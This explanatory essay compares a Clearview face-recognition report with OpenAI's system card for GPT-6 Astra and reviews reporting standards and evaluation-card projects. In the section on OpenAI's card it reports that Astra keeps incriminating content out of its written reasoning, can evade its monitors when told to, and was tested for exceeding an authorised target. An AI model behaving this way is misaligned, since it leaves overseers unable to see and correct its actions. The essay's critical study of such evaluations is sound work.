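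| Reviewers? | Names and biographies only | Names several outside testers; OpenAI's general terms are in a separate document |
| Missing since last time? | No earlier report | Two retired tests, with a reason |
| Headline wider than the test? | Yes, on demographic groups | The launch page is bolder than the card |

#### Clearview's report

Lippman and colleagues disclosed the size of the gallery, the fixed threshold, the number of people from each legislature and how they had judged the matches. They also said that they had sometimes used saved copies of web pages because the originals had disappeared. A careful reader could discover the test's main fault from the report alone, which is that it included no search for anyone outside the gallery.

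Some of the missing details matter more than others. The report sets no pass mark in advance, but a perfect score would have met any pass mark. The missing version number also matters little, because customers could not change the threshold and so could not have been using a different one. The report doesn't record whether the panel ran other tests, but the panel searched for every sitting member of each legislature it chose, which left it little room to drop unfavourable cases.

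The missing information about who chose the panel mattered more. In 2019, a reader could not have told whether Clearview had approached three strangers or whether, as reporters later found, one of the company's founders had introduced a panellist. But the reader could have asked Clearview how the panel was chosen.

The report also concludes that accuracy was consistent across racial and demographic groups, but it doesn't give the number of people in any group. The claim is true in the sense that the test found no errors in any group. But a perfect result in a group of 30 people would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

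#### OpenAI's card

OpenAI's overview includes unwelcome findings that a developer interested only in flattering results would have left out. Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines its danger levels. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

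The comparisons with earlier models need more care. OpenAI built one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It also measured resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that attacker models had written to defeat past GPT models. Choosing items this way favours a new model even if it is no better. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are independent. If testers try both models on only the requests that the old one mishandled, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good.

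Real models share many weaknesses, and an old model may handle a request properly on a second try, so the true effect is smaller. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' low scores on the jailbreak prompts are expected. It also ran a fairer test, in which attackers adapted their strategy to each model, and Astra again beat the earlier models. For this test, OpenAI reports how the success rate changes with the number of attempts allowed, which is much more useful than a single score.

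OpenAI also tested for the opposite error, refusing legitimate requests. The card reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones, which a model could not achieve by refusing everything.

The figures on flags are harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not give the share of flags that were correct. Part of the difference could also come from the monitor missing more, since OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. But better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, because nobody told Astra to evade monitors in ordinary coding work, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that it breaks fewer rules.

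Many of the safety tests used the model without the extra safeguards that customers get. This is a sensible way to test the model itself, and it probably makes the product look worse than it is. OpenAI kept the protections on in its tests for users under 18. Anthropic states near the start of its September card that tests used the model's final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, is less careful than the model's card. It calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", and reports that it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards". The comparison omits whether Astra had safeguards and how many cases there were. A result of 0% would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14% if there were 20 cases, but only up to 0.3% if there were 1,000. Readers can look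 for both missing details in the card's alignment section. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning there that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

#### What the change log reveals

OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models were scoring too close to the maximum. That is a good reason to retire a test, and it will soon apply to others. Astra scored 99.99% on one of the remaining tests, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

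The change log also records that OpenAI removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and that it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had configured the test wrongly. The entry does not give the old scores or show whether the new ones are higher. A reader who had saved the first version of the card could compare the old and new scores. Someone who first read the card in October would at least learn from the log that the scores had changed.

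The overview also does not give the number of versions tested. Developers routinely test many snapshots of a model during training, so the number may well be large. That would matter if OpenAI had picked the final version because it scored best on the same safety tests that OpenAI then published, but nothing in the overview indicates this.

The card's length also makes it hard to confirm that a detail is missing. A reader can be certain within ten minutes that Lippman and colleagues did not state a fee or name a sponsor, but someone who has searched the card for an hour without finding a detail may have missed it.

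### Registers and reporting standards

Some of these checks are possible only because developers were required to record information. In medicine, researchers describe a trial in a public register before they enrol patients. The entry gives the treatments, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome, and the register assigns an identification number that the published article should quote.

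A reader can look up an article's registry number, open the earliest version of the entry, and compare its outcome and number of participants with those in the article. Searching the register for the drug's name can also turn up finished trials that were never published, but only if they were registered. Turner and colleagues listed no registry number for the five missing vilazodone trials, so a search would probably not have found them.

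A register records a trial's plan but does not assess it. A company can register a trial that gives the rival drug at a poor dose and then follow the plan exactly. The entry still helps because a specialist can object to the dose before the results are known.

Reporting standards list what a published account should contain. The standard for randomised trials, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), dates from 1996, and its 2025 version has 30 items. Authors should state the primary outcome and any change to it after the trial began. They should describe the funder's role and account for the participants at each stage, usually in a flow diagram. A reader can see from the diagram how many people dropped out before the final analysis.

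STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) covers medical tests for whether a person has a condition. Its questions also apply to face recognition, text detectors and other systems that raise alarms. Under the 2015 version, researchers should report how they selected their cases, which threshold they used and whether they chose it in advance. They should also include a table comparing the test's results with the truth. In Clearview's case, the row for people outside the gallery would have been empty, so even a hurried reader might have noticed that no such people were tested.

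Both standards concern how researchers report a study, not how they run it. A trial with an unfair comparator can meet every item on the CONSORT list as long as the paper describes the comparator accurately.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

AI researchers have proposed similar standards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how AI evaluations are reported and proposes a short summary card for each model. The card lists the languages and input types tested, and gives the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability. It also covers safety tests and outside risk assessments. The paper asks developers to provide a form for challenging their claims, name the team that will reply and publish a timetable for its decisions.

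Blanks on the sample cards are hard to interpret. The card for a small Qwen3 model lists 11 tests of ability but gives a metric for only five, and "N.A" fills its safety and outside assessment sections. On the card for OLMo 2, "N.A" also appears where the developer reported a score with worked examples in the prompt but none without them. The same abbreviation can stand for a missing detail, an unreported test or a test that nobody ran. The sample cards also have no field for the number of versions tested or for a pass threshold set in advance.

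*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger project with a confusingly similar name, collected published results automatically instead of asking developers to fill in another form. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. For each result, the site shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with other scores.

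Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting required for complete setup documentation. For most tests, the only required settings were the maximum output length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Tests of AI agents also required the evaluation's plan and limits, which were missing every time.

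For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and somebody else had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. This doesn't show that developers concealed the settings, because the database contains only what its software and contributors captured, and they may have missed a temperature listed in a system card's appendix, for example. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be empty either by choice or because nobody captured the information.

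The project's own guides are less consistent. For journalists, Evaluation Cards describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", though an empty field cannot show that the omission was deliberate. The same guide sensibly advises against reporting a blank as a failure. The guide for policymakers adds that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety (Evaluation Cards). A blank in the safety section is therefore no reason to think a model is either dangerous or safe.

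The share of incomplete records also depends on when and how they are counted. The Evaluation Cards website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now covers 134,652 combinations and lists 78% as having an undisclosed setting, down from 96.5% in the paper. New records or a different counting rule could explain the fall, so it does not establish that developers have become more open.

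Readers can seldom check a score against another organisation's result. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. This is not necessarily worse than Epoch AI's reruns, where no difference was statistically significant, because the threshold doesn't account for chance and the organisations may have used different settings.

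No benchmark in the collection linked to a plan registered in advance. Reuel and colleagues chose to leave the recording of most pre-test decisions to separate registration systems, so even a complete Evaluation Card may not show whether the developer chose its standard for success before or after it saw the score.

### What a failed check is worth

A warning sign's likelihood ratio is the share of misleading evaluations that show the sign divided by the share of sound ones that do. The 96.5% figure limits how informative a missing setting can be. Suppose half of the results in the collection are misleading and every one of those lacks a setting. For 96.5% of all results to lack a setting, 93% of the sound ones must lack one too. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08, so a reader who was 50% confident that a result was misleading should become only 52% confident after learning that it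 lacks a setting.

Academic work has similar gaps. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) examined 55 papers on systems built around language models and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness. Many of the researchers presumably had no product to sell, so the omissions seem to be mostly a habit of the field.

Other failed checks are much more serious. A test that included no strangers cannot support a claim that the software rarely names them, however honest the company is. A reader can establish faults of this kind from the document by asking about the test set, the counts and the headline. Questions about reviewers, registration and missing details mostly give a reason to look further.

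Honest small developers will fail some of the checks. Suppose three people sell software that spots diseased tomato plants. They have one test set, no outside reviewers, no dated plan and no earlier report, so they answer several of the ten questions poorly. Their software may still be excellent. If they publish how many healthy and diseased plants it identified correctly, a farmer can learn more from those counts than from a long card full of percentages.

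Counting failed checks is a bad way to judge an evaluation. If each of the ten checks wrongly flagged 15% of sound evaluations, and the flags were independent, about 80% of sound evaluations would get at least one flag (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Large companies would tend to get fewer flags because they have staff to write policies and hire reviewers.

A careful developer can also technically pass every check and still design a flattering test. It can include strangers in a face recognition test but choose ones who look nothing like anyone in the gallery. It can run a private pilot, set the pass mark just below the pilot score, and then register the plan for the official test. It can pick the most lenient reviewers in the field and disclose that it paid them. As more developers learn what readers look for, good answers will become less informative.

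Reporting counts is harder to reduce to a formality, because readers can use the counts to calculate rates that the developer left out. If a developer drops a test this year, readers can still find last year's score in saved copies of the old report.

Studies of CONSORT have mostly measured whether authors report their trials more completely, not whether readers catch misleading results. The two AI proposals do not measure that either. Dhar and colleagues recommend usability studies with the people who would read the cards. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, whose comments were generally positive, and plan more systematic tests. None of this work shows how often readers using the ten questions above would catch a misleading evaluation.

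Measuring a check's likelihood ratio would require a set of evaluations already known to be sound or misleading. The FDA's files on the newer antidepressants allow a very small test of one check, whether a trial has a registry number. Among the trials that were not positive, six of the eight that journals omitted or reported too favourably had no number, compared with one of the seven that they reported faithfully. The likelihood ratio is 75% ÷ 14%, or about 5, which would make the check fairly informative.

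All six were unpublished, so journal readers could not have applied the check to them. The two trials behind the flattering desvenlafaxine article both had registry numbers, which would have reassured a reader who checked only for a number. A reader who looked up both entries could have noticed that the company had registered two separate trials and asked what each had found on its own.
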